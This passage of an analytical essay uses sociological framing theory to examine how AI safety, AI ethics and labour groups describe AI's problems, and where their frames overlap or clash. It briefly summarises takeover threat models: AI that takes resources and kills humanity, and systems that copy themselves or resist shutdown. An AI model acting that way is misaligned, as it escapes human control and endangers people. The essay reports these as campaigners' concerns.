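# How framing choices split or unite AI safety, AI ethics and labour coalitions

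## The three groups and the theory of framing

Three groups press governments and companies to put limits on artificial intelligence. People in AI safety worry mostly about catastrophe, people in AI ethics about injustice and misuse already under way, and trade unionists about work. Their demands often overlap. All three tend to want outsiders to inspect AI systems, companies to disclose more, and a human being to answer for important decisions. But they describe the problem differently. Sociologists call such a description a frame, and it covers what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. Frames matter to anyone who wants the groups to form a coalition, in which separate organisations act together for a common aim while keeping their own identities, and equally to anyone who doubts that such a coalition would last or be a good idea.

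### Safety, ethics and labour

AI safety began around 2000 among a few researchers and philosophers who asked whether people could control machines more capable than themselves. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the question to a wide readership in 2014. Over the following decade philanthropists paid for research institutes, and AI companies hired safety researchers. Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which advocates took jobs in companies, governments and think tanks and argued for caution from there. They could point to a US executive order of October 2023 with transparency rules, to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, and to parts of the EU's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. Typical organisations are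 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, and the protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI. Most of the field asks for tests of dangerous abilities before release, published safety plans and a duty to report accidents. PauseAI wants to halt development of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental work.

AI ethics grew out of research on biased software in the 2010s. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her; Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Other typical organisations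 are Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute in New York, and older civil-liberties groups do much of the same work. These groups ask for audits for discrimination, limits on police use of face recognition, a right to contest automated decisions, and consent from the people whose data companies use.

Organised labour is by far the oldest of the three groups, and it routinely bargains over machines. In 1960 dockers on the US Pacific coast accepted mechanised cargo handling in return for guarantees of work and pay. AI became a leading issue in union politics in 2023, when Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and its actors for 118. The writers won a contract under which a studio cannot require them to use AI and must tell them when it gives them AI-written material. The actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves. Typical labour organisations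 include these guilds, general unions like the Teamsters, who want human operators in self-driving lorries, and federations like the AFL-CIO. Unions usually ask for notice before AI is introduced, the right to bargain over how it is introduced, and limits on automated surveillance and dismissal.

The groups overlap, and many people belong to more than one. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to warn that AI might take control from people, also warns about unemployment. Also in 2023, workers in Nairobi who had screened violent and abusive material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. Their complaint about low pay and psychological damage in the making of AI concerns labour and AI ethics equally. PauseAI US calls itself a big tent, and its organising director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any worry about AI as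 long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

### How framing works

The word "frame" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it in 1974 for the "schemata of interpretation" by which people make sense of what happens to them. Scholars of protest took it up in the 1980s because earlier accounts had treated grievances as given. People can put up with a bad situation for decades when they see it as a misfortune, and begin to organise when they come to see it as a wrong. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator can call this bad luck, progress or theft, and calling it theft gives her an opponent.

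The American sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks in a 1988 chapter. Diagnostic framing names the problem and its cause, as when an artist says that companies trained their models on her work without asking. Prognostic framing names the remedy, such as a law that requires a licence for training data. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act, for instance that the guild's contract expires in May, so the studios have to listen now. The scheme predates their chapter. The reading list for *Soc 924*, a graduate course at the University of Wisconsin, traces it to a 1973 textbook by John Wilson, and students are asked to consider whether later writers improved the idea or repackaged it.

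*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) collects evidence on the difficulties of each job. People who agree on a problem may still disagree about its cause, and the cause they settle on narrows the remedies that seem reasonable to them. This is a reason to doubt how long a coalition like PauseAI's can hold together people who share a solution and little else. Benford found a different difficulty with motivation when he studied the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s. Activists gave four kinds of reason to act: the severity of the threat, its urgency, how much a campaign could achieve, and moral duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed they could achieve anything, and they compensated by appealing to duty. Campaigners who talk about human extinction face much the same problem.

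Organisations and the public also seem to emphasise different framing tasks. Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues (2024) studied 1.85 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2019 about guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights in *Framing Social Movements on Social Media*. They labelled 6,000 by hand and trained a program to label the rest. Movement organisations wrote far more about remedies and calls to action than journalists or ordinary users did, while diagnosis was most common in replies, where people argue with one another. If AI is similar, the leaders of three organisations could agree on a list of demands fairly quickly while their supporters still disagreed about what the problem is.

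An organisation also has to fit its frame to the people it hopes to win. Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, called this frame alignment. From fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood campaigns they distinguished four ways of doing it:

- Frame bridging links two existing frames that share a concern but that nobody has yet connected. Opponents of secret welfare algorithms and people who fear secret work on dangerous models both object to secrecy, and a joint campaign for disclosure would be a bridge.
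- Frame amplification strengthens something the audience already believes. A parents' campaign about chatbots can build on the conviction that companies should not experiment on children.
- Frame extension widens a group's frame to take in concerns that matter to possible allies. An AI safety group does this when it adds job loss to its programme in the hope of interesting unions.
- Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. An office worker who thought of her AI assistant as a handy tool may come to see it as a record of her work from which her employer will train her replacement.

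Bridging requires the least change, since both sides keep their existing beliefs. Benford and Snow suspect that it is among the most common strategies, and they cite West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund who used it to reach peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Extension is riskier. In several of the movements they review, it set off quarrels about ideological purity and about which group the new issue belonged to. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, members extended the frame and their leaders disliked the result. Such quarrels are frame disputes, which are open disagreements within or between movements over the problem, the remedy or how to present them.

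How well a frame works depends on its resonance, the degree to which it fits what people already believe and have experienced. Resonance has two parts, credibility and closeness to the audience's life. When judging credibility, people ask whether campaigners act as they talk, which is an obvious weakness for anyone who warns that AI could kill everybody while working at a company that builds it. They also look for evidence they can point to, such as a chat log or a round of redundancies, and consider who is speaking. Disarmament groups put former defence officials on their platforms, and AI campaigns do the same with former employees of AI companies. Closeness depends on whether the frame touches values the audience holds dear, matches their daily experience and fits stories their culture already tells. Catastrophic risk does badly on daily experience but rather well on stories, since nearly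 everyone knows one about a creation that escapes its maker.

Most of these factors are still hypotheses, as Benford and Snow acknowledge. One of the better-supported findings comes from Ketelaars (2016), *What strikes the responsive chord*, which found that frames resonated more with protest participants when they appealed to everyday life than when they were abstract, technical or distant. Frames that blamed a specific person or organisation also resonated more than those that blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. "Your employer is replacing you with this software" appeals to everyday life and blames a specific organisation, while "competition between AI developers endangers humanity" does neither. The participants had already turned out to protest, so the evidence is more relevant to keeping supporters than to recruiting new ones.

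A few frames are broad enough for several movements to use at once. Snow and Benford called these master frames, and rights is the standard example. Campaigners for a right to one's own likeness, a right to a human decision or a right to strike over automation can all use it without having much else in common. Benford and Snow retell Rita Noonan's study of women's protest in Chile, where the left's master frame of the 1950s and 1960s dealt only with the working class and left feminists no room. The "return to democracy" frame of the 1980s had room for them. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied the West German campaigns, proposed a general rule that the more problems a frame covers, the more groups it can reach, as long as people can see a plausible connection between the problems. An AI coalition's shared frame, the common description of the problem under which its members act together,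 has to make that connection plausible.

### Four frames and what they compete for

Four frames recur in arguments about AI. The welfare frame concerns harm to people's wellbeing now, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself or a program that wrongly stops a family's benefits. The job loss frame covers losing work and losing control over it, as when software sets a warehouse worker's pace. The consent frame concerns having a say in how one's data, likeness, workplace or town is used. The catastrophic risk frame concerns harm on the scale of a society or larger. The most extreme case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

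No frame belongs to only one group, and the same event can fit every frame. Suppose a hospital chain buys an AI system to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A patient group may object that the system misses illness in people who were rare in its training data, which is a welfare complaint. Nurses may see the system as the first step towards cutting their jobs. Someone else will ask who allowed the vendor to train on patients' records. A safety researcher will worry that thousands of hospitals now depend on one model whose reasoning no one can check.

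Would these people help or hinder one another? That depends on what their frames are competing for, and there are four possibilities.

Attention is the most familiar. It is scarce, and an issue's salience, meaning how important people think it is compared with other issues, can change without any change in their views on it. A frame that makes AI as a whole more salient helps every group, but one that fills the only hearing of the year crowds out the rest. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with those of members of the US Congresses that sat from 2017 to early 2021. Public discussion led politicians' attention to AI, but when he separated economic, geopolitical and ethical frames, the effect appeared only for the economic one. So in those years talk of jobs and growth might have drawn Congress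 towards AI when talk of bias did not. The data predate ChatGPT, and politicians have heard much more about every frame since.

Groups often find it harder to agree on whom or what to blame than on which problem deserves attention. The disarmament groups that Benford studied agreed about the bomb but disagreed over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. In AI, the possible targets of blame include the employer who buys a system, the company that built it, the race among such companies and the government that let it happen. De Simone complains that some safety people still divide AI companies into good and bad, while he thinks all the leading ones are running the same race. An advocate who hopes to persuade a company from within has a practical reason to resist a frame that blames it.

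A remedy that one group wants can help another group, make no difference to it or work against it. A duty to report accidents helps both people hurt by chatbots and people watching for early signs of catastrophe. A pause in training stronger models would do nothing for a man arrested because an existing system misidentified his face. A licensing regime that confined the strongest models to a few approved companies might reassure a safety researcher while adding to the concentration of power that many in AI ethics regard as the problem.

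The last factor is money and influence, which campaigners mention least in public. Organisations seek grants, members, staff and invitations to testify from some of the same people, so even two groups with nearly identical demands can compete for one foundation's budget.

Two frames can reinforce each other in one respect and compete in another, so asking only whether they conflict is too general. Job loss and catastrophic risk may raise each other's salience, since a person who fears for her job starts to follow AI news and sees warnings about catastrophe there. The same two frames can conflict over remedies if a union would accept the technology in exchange for good contract terms and a safety group would not accept it on any terms. Welfare and catastrophic risk frames can lead to the same reporting law while their advocates compete for the same donors.

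### Words, interests and resources

The main complaint against framing theory is that it gives too much weight to words and too little to interests and resources. Benford, one of the theory's founders, made much of this case in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997). He objected that researchers usually start from a movement that succeeded, look up what its activists said, and credit the words with the success. They seldom study framing that failed, so their findings could not prove them wrong. Much of the literature, he wrote, treats recruitment as a matter of "pushing the appropriate rhetorical button". It also relies on interviews with leaders, newspaper reports and movement documents, which reveal little about what ordinary members think. In the same way, a joint letter from the heads of an AI safety institute and a union is weak evidence of what the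 union's lorry drivers think.

Steve Valocchi studied how the American civil rights movement came to frame its cause as one of rights and integration. He found that which of the movement's rival frames won depended on who controlled the funding, who had politicians' favour, and which organisations those politicians repressed, rather than on how well each frame resonated. On this account, a frame can win because its backers are rich or safe from repression, and look resonant afterwards.

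Snow and Benford answer that they never left interests out. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, a reply to the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Hank Johnston, they quote their 1986 definition of alignment as a fit between a person's "interests, values and beliefs" and an organisation's activities, goals and ideology. Oliver and Johnston had criticised researchers for using "frame" as a loose synonym for ideology, and Snow and Benford agree that the terms differ. They see ideology as a stock of beliefs that activists draw on, and framing as what activists do with those beliefs in meetings and arguments, where researchers can watch them. Elsewhere they accept that the political system, the surrounding culture and the audience all limit what framing can achieve. Benford goes further and calls for research that combines structural and interpretive explanations, which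 he thinks may complement each other.

This clarifies what the theory claims more than how much frames matter. The 1986 claim was that some form of frame alignment is necessary for taking part in a movement, not that it is sufficient. A better slogan will not turn a construction union against data centres if its members earn their living from them. Benford and Snow could cite only one systematic study of whether framing helps movements reach their goals, Daniel Cress and Snow's study of 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. It found six combinations of conditions that led to some success. A clear account of the problem, the remedy or both appeared more consistently than anything else, and no other condition, whether organisational, tactical or political, appeared in more than three of the six. The sample was small and the organisations were very poor, and Benford and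 Snow themselves say that a single study cannot prove the point for movements in general.

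## Setting out what each group says is wrong, who is to blame and what should be done

People building a coalition usually know their own frame well but know their partners' frames only from hearsay. A safety researcher may suppose that unions want to ban software, and a union official may suppose that AI safety is about killer robots. Writing down each frame from documents by people who hold it corrects these misunderstandings. Each entry needs to state the problem, who is to blame, the remedy, the time horizon and the reason to act. Snow and Benford's scheme of framing tasks does not include the time horizon, but it matters here because some of these harms have already happened and others depend on systems that do not exist yet.

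### Welfare

Part of the welfare frame concerns decisions that software makes about people. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in October 2022, remains a clear statement of this concern, although it had no legal force and did not outlast the Biden administration. It warns about systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and that make mistakes or treat people worse because of their race or sex. In one of its examples, a hospital refused a woman pain medicine because its software had mixed up her records with her dog's. Even after she found the error, doctors were afraid to overrule the software. The *Blueprint* holds both the makers and the users of such systems responsible. It calls for tests for discrimination before and during use, notice that a system is at work, and access to a person who can correct mistakes.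 It bases these demands on equal treatment, which the law already requires of human bank clerks.

The rest of the frame concerns chatbots, especially when children use them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which grew out of a meeting in New Orleans that January, gives a full list of demands. Companies would have to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts or worsen mental illness. Companies could not create emotional attachment in order to exploit a child, or keep people hooked with flattery. Executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children could face criminal penalties. This part of the frame blames companies that earn money from attachment, a much narrower target than in the White House document, and hardly anyone needs persuading that children deserve protection.

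That makes the chatbot half of the frame easy for groups to share without agreeing on much else. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is best known for warning about extreme risks. Yet in March 2026 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, told state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots.

The welfare camp has two long-standing internal disagreements. Parents' groups often want companies to check users' ages, while civil-liberties groups object that this makes every adult identify themselves too. The declaration has clauses on both child protection and privacy, but none on which should take priority. The other disagreement is over whether to fix biased systems or get rid of them. A face recognition program that works equally well on everyone is fairer, but it is also better for watching everyone,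 so an audit that satisfies one campaigner may alarm another.

### Job loss

On 16 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a press conference with the leaders of some of the largest American unions. Axios reported in *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* that he blamed Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison, who he said want to replace human workers. Unless people react, he said, millions of lorry, bus and taxi drivers will very probably lose their jobs within a decade. He appealed partly to fairness and partly to loyalty to fellow humans, saying "we believe in human beings". Ketelaars found that protesters respond to specific culprits, which suggests that naming the four men was a good choice.

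The labour movement was much less united on remedies. Sanders wants a moratorium on data centres while policymakers study the effects. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wants workers to have their share of the profits and a 32-hour week, which some AI enthusiasts also think possible. A moratorium would stop construction, whereas Fain's demands would give workers some of the gains if it went ahead. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, who has grown closer to President Trump, has called on the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, came closest to the language of AI safety when she called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous".

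In another version of the frame, set out by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, in *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026), losing control of the work matters more than losing the job. Many workers like tools that take over repetitive tasks but resist "unilateral deployment", when an employer brings in AI without asking how it will affect workload, safety, evaluation or pay. The institute therefore mainly blames employers, helped by decades of weakened labour law, and sees the harm as already here. It calls for bargaining, along with state laws, and opposes federal preemption, in which a US national law overrides state laws on the same subject, because protections have been appearing in the states. In 2025 legislators in more than 40 states introduced over 350 bills on AI at work.

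The Roosevelt Institute sorts union responses by how far workers shape the technology. National Nurses United mostly tries to set limits, such as keeping unproven systems out of clinical work. In its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, over 60 per cent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The National Domestic Workers Alliance has instead built its own AI tool, Ask Aya, which explains workers' rights and coaches them for negotiations. The American Federation of Teachers co-founded an academy that trains teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its president, Randi Weingarten, also spoke beside Sanders in April. Those two choices are hard to reconcile for someone who thinks AI companies plan to replace teachers, but not for someone who objects only to AI being imposed on workers.

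Employment figures are far more relevant to the replacement version than to the other. The best-known American evidence is *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed payroll records from the company ADP through June 2026 and found no general loss of jobs linked to AI. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19 per cent gap reflects both a fall of about 11 per cent in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and growth of about 10 per cent in the rest, so a campaign claim that AI has destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs would be wrong. The economists also decline to say how much of the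 gap AI caused. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

French and Canadian researchers have found less evidence that AI is reducing employment. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique, in *IA générative*, put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But departures also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. At Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the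 pandemic, population change or trade tensions with the United States. A later study by the same agency, reported in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), was also inconclusive about AI.

There is moderate evidence that AI is making it harder for young people to start in certain occupations, but little evidence that it is destroying jobs in general. This is awkward for organisers because, in the American data, the change comes mostly from employers hiring fewer beginners, and people who were never hired get no redundancy notice and belong to no union. The Roosevelt Institute points to a related difficulty, which researchers at the Brookings Institution call the "Great Mismatch": the sectors most exposed to AI, such as legal services and finance, are among the least unionised.

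### Consent

Kate Devlin, who teaches AI and society at King's College London, gives the consent frame in its most general form in *Down with AI doom* (2026). She says technology is "used on us" as well as by us, and people have no say in how it develops. Of the British people her institute surveyed, 70 per cent thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. Devlin says the harm is already under way. She blames the large technology companies and the idea that technology simply arrives and society adapts, which hides the people who made the decisions. She argues for action on the grounds that the public has numbers and money, and cites lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres and tens of thousands of letters to MPs about private data.

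Groups want people to be asked for consent to different things, so their remedies differ. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, demands that publishers get consent before using members' work to train AI. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would let people delete their personal data from training sets and even from a system's inferences about them, which is hard to do reliably once a company has trained its model. Video game performers went on strike for nearly a year and in 2025 won a contract that requires companies to get informed consent for digital replicas. At work, people first need to know that a system exists before they can consent to it, and researchers at Cornell found that many home care workers do not know that algorithms influence their hours, pay and access to clients. Demands for local consent mostly concern data centres, where residents want a decision before construction starts.

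The main disagreement is over who gives consent. If individuals do, an actor may sell the right to copy her voice and her colleagues have to compete with the copy, whereas if a group does, a majority can stop her. The game performers' contract combines the two by letting performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that a studio cannot use replicas to break it. Devlin also proposes both personal and collective action, but her own survey is evidence against the personal kind. A boycott does little against software that an employer or a phone maker has already installed. One respondent she quotes made the same distinction between giving up AI oneself and no longer being exposed to it.

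The consent frame also differs from the others in what it would allow. Under it, a monitoring system is acceptable if a union has freely bargained over it and agreed to it, even if a privacy campaigner thinks the system is monstrous.

### Catastrophic risk

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the starkest statement of this frame. It warns about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing in their goals by hand, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training leaves a system with aims that nobody chose and nobody can reliably read. They argue that a superintelligence with such aims would take the resources it needed, and humanity would die as a side effect. They blame the companies and a race that each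 company and country is afraid to leave. They want an international halt, which governments would enforce by controlling the advanced chips that AI needs. They give no date because they think the outcome is easy to predict but the timing is hard.

A frame this severe can make people lose hope, as Benford found among disarmament activists. Yudkowsky and Soares try to counter this by pointing out that governments that could have fought a nuclear war have so far avoided one.

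The other route to catastrophe is misuse, where people are the danger from the start. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also from 2025, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper warns that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons and that a state with a large lead in AI could dominate the others. It proposes keeping advanced chips and the files of powerful models away from rogue groups, and relying on each major power's ability to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. It also calls for the United States to keep competing. Anyone who takes this paper as the safety position will therefore expect a national security policy rather than the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

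The Pro-Human AI Declaration falls between the two. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support, which adds a demand for consent to a clause about catastrophe. It also calls for a working off-switch on powerful systems and a ban on systems that copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These demands bring the frame closer to the present, since an engineer can check for an off-switch today.

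People in AI safety also disagree about whether to work at the companies that build the most powerful systems. Some who accept much of this diagnosis work there, reasoning that someone will build the technology anyway and that it is better if careful people are among the first. Others think this reasoning is itself a cause of the race.

### Oversold or dangerously capable

People in AI ethics even disagree about whether AI is powerful at all. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, directs research at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the linguist Emily Bender. They argue that companies exaggerate what their products can do and that the exaggeration itself does harm. Hanna calls its effect in the workplace "a cudgel against the working class". Introducing an interview with her in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, Hayes (2026) writes that the business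 world expects AI to eliminate workers, but that employers far more often use it to watch, control and devalue them. On this view, the threat of replacement gives an employer power in negotiations whether or not the software can do the job.

Others who care about the same injustices think the systems are dangerous because they work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has argued for years that people could lose control of machines that pursue their objectives too well.

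The general claim that AI's capabilities are "oversold" has become much less convincing since Bender and Hanna's book came out, because AI systems have taken on more and more skilled work. The claim is more convincing when applied to particular products. A good sales presentation can still persuade a hospital to buy a bad triage system, however well the best models perform elsewhere. Hanna's argument about bargaining power does not depend on AI's general capabilities either.

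Employment data probably won't settle soon whether the software works. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI helps workers do their tasks. We would expect this pattern if the software works, but also if managers merely believed the sales pitch and stopped hiring. Managers who had made a mistake should eventually notice and hire again, but the gap has widened, which is weak evidence that the software works.

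The disagreement about superintelligence restricts a coalition's wording more than its demands. A sceptic can support audits, company liability and limits on workplace surveillance without believing that anyone will build a superintelligence. But she will not sign a letter that opens by saying one is near, because to her it reads like an advertisement for the companies she opposes. This objection was partly why the 2023 dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms was so bitter.

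### The welfare of AI systems

"Welfare" can also refer to the welfare of AI systems. Some people think these systems may come to have experiences and could then be wronged. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute opposes giving AI systems rights, but *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) describes how strongly some users already feel about AI models. Early in 2026 a campaign called "Save 4o" formed against OpenAI's replacement of its 4o model, which some campaigners thought cruel. More than a hundred people went to a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had withdrawn. The Sentience Institute, a research group, wants the law to recognise sentient beings as legal persons, able to hold rights and duties. The United Foundation for AI Rights compares bans on AI personhood with the laws that once denied women the vote.

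A short clause in the Pro-Human AI Declaration rules out legal personhood for AI systems and says developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood", a phrase that would be pointless if no machine could ever deserve it. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the conclusion stated in its title. The writer would welcome a ban on artificial sentience, but for the sake of beings who could not represent themselves, and would leave the decision to international talks rather than a closed meeting in New Orleans.

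Brakel argues against AI personhood on grounds that do not depend on whether machines can feel. A company could set up an AI system as a separate legal person, let it take risks that the company would not take in its own name, and let it fail if things went wrong. One person, one vote depends on nobody being able to mass-produce persons, and an AI system with a right to free speech could sue to stop a law that requires labels on AI-generated text. It is also unclear how a court would punish a program. Most people in the United States seem to agree with his conclusion. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77 per cent of registered voters wanted AI always treated as a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

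On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told scientists at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute. The text of the address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), quotes his encyclical, which says that AI systems have no experience, no body, and no joy or pain. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood would risk obscuring human responsibility and leave injured people facing an entity without a face. He also insisted on human control over decisions about life, liberty and the use of force, and said that the principles are largely known but the world lacks institutions to apply them.

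According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on such laws, legislators in twelve American states have since 2022 introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The sponsors' motives include religious belief, human accountability and child safety. The researchers share some of these concerns but think the bills premature, because experts disagree about whether a machine could be conscious and legislation cannot settle the question. They add that a ban on lawsuits against a chatbot will not stop a child from growing attached to it.

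Whether people who worry about the welfare of AI systems can join a coalition whose slogan is "humans first" depends on the demand. They can agree that nobody should build machines that might suffer, since not building them would prevent both the suffering and the rivalry with humans. They can also agree that companies should answer for the harm their systems do, and the researchers who criticise the state bills also want lawmakers to clarify liability for it. Many people concerned about AI welfare have no fixed view on personhood, and some think it could make AI more dangerous by letting systems gather property and power. They could also ask for protection without personhood, as laws against cruelty protect animals that cannot own anything or sue.

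They cannot easily promise that no AI system will ever have legal standing, whatever it turns out to be. If a system became sentient without anyone designing it to be, the declaration's first half would still deny it legal standing, even though the second half had failed to prevent its sentience. Brakel's arguments leave them some room to make an exception for such a system, because those arguments concern copies and accountability, but Leo XIV's premise leaves almost none.

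Unions, parents' groups and churches lose little support by opposing AI personhood, because few of their members want rights for software. The loss falls mainly on AI safety, since many people who take AI welfare seriously belong to the same circles as safety researchers and their funders. A coalition that wanted to keep these people could demand that companies stay liable and that nobody set out to build sentient machines, without saying what machines can feel. It would then lose the simple message "tools, not persons", which religious members may value more than the researchers' support.

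### The four frames side by side

Every group blames AI companies, among others. The groups differ much more on when the harm happens. Biased decisions were already doing harm years ago, while Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when the harm they warn of will come.

| | Welfare | Job loss | Consent | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Biased or careless decisions; chatbots that harm children and people in crisis | Replacement by AI, or AI that employers impose without asking | No say over the use of one's data, likeness, workplace or town | Loss of control over very capable AI; its use for mass killing or domination |
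| Who is to blame | Makers and users of the systems; companies that profit from attachment | Billionaire owners in one version, employers in the other | Large technology companies and the belief that change is inevitable | Companies and states in a race; terrorists and rival powers |
| Remedy | Audits, tests before release, a human who can correct errors, penalties for executives | Bargaining rights, state laws, safety drivers, shorter hours, a data centre moratorium | Permission in advance and a real chance to refuse | A halt or conditional ban, off-switches, control of chips |
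| Time horizon | Now | Now for control and for some young job seekers; within a decade for drivers, on Sanders's forecast | Now | Unknown; perhaps soon |
| Reason to act | Equal treatment; protection of children | Fairness and solidarity; the power to bargain | Self-rule; strength in numbers | Survival |
| Main disagreement inside | Repair systems or abolish them; age checks or privacy | Stop AI, share its gains or help to design it | Individual or collective consent | Halt, manage the race or build carefully |
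| Where its advocates state it | The White House blueprint; Future of Life Institute | Axios; Roosevelt Institute | Devlin; the NewsGuild's demands | Yudkowsky and Soares; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang; Future of Life Institute |

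## Finding where the frames conflict: the quarrel over distraction

Comparing the four frames shows where the groups differ, but many differences never cause trouble. Two organisations can disagree about why a company behaves badly and still sue it together. Coalition builders need to know which differences people fight over. In AI, the bitterest fight has been over the charge that talk of human extinction distracts from harm that is already happening.

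### Three kinds of dispute

Benford's *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993) offers a way to sort such fights. He worked in Austin, Texas, where several groups campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1980s. He took part in their activities, interviewed members and collected their documents, looking for occasions when activists disagreed about how to interpret the arms race. He found disagreements throughout the movement, of three kinds:

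- Disputes over the problem are about what is wrong and who caused it. Some Austin groups wanted to go after the forces behind the arms race, such as the weapons industry, while others preferred to attack particular policies and politicians, according to *The Role of Ideas*, a university teaching text.
- Disputes over the remedy are about what to do. Among American opponents of the death penalty, some go to court to stop individual executions and others put their effort into abolition.
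- Disputes over presentation are about what to tell the public. Activists may agree on the facts and still argue about "how reality should be presented so as to maximize mobilization", as Benford put it.

The quarrels did both harm and good, according to the summary of his findings in *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019), a review of research on conflict inside movements. Disputes drained some organisations until they stopped campaigning and caused some splits, but they spurred other organisations on and in some cases made members more united. They also helped groups divide up the work of persuasion, so that each could put the case in its own way. Benford and Snow list similarly mixed results from the movement against the death penalty, a Black feminist collective and the American labour movement.

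Other movements give a better idea of which disputes are dangerous. William Gamson, who studied 53 American protest groups, found that formal splits were associated with failure, though he did not count the groups that quarrelled and stayed together. The National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, lost many of its union members early on when it endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. Both sides thought that women got a bad deal at work, but those members sided with their unions, which had long championed protective laws for working women that the amendment would have struck down.

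That suggests a dispute over the remedy is most dangerous when the remedy would take away something one partner already has. People can live with a dispute over the problem for years if they want the same law. Some disputes over presentation are as trivial as they look, but Ghaziani's research gives reason not to assume so. Organisers of a gay and lesbian march on Washington fought at length over whether its title should mention bisexual and transgender people, and the decision affected fundraising, the demands and the choice of speakers.

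### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter, reproduced in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, said labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It also asked, in a sentence each, whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over all the jobs.

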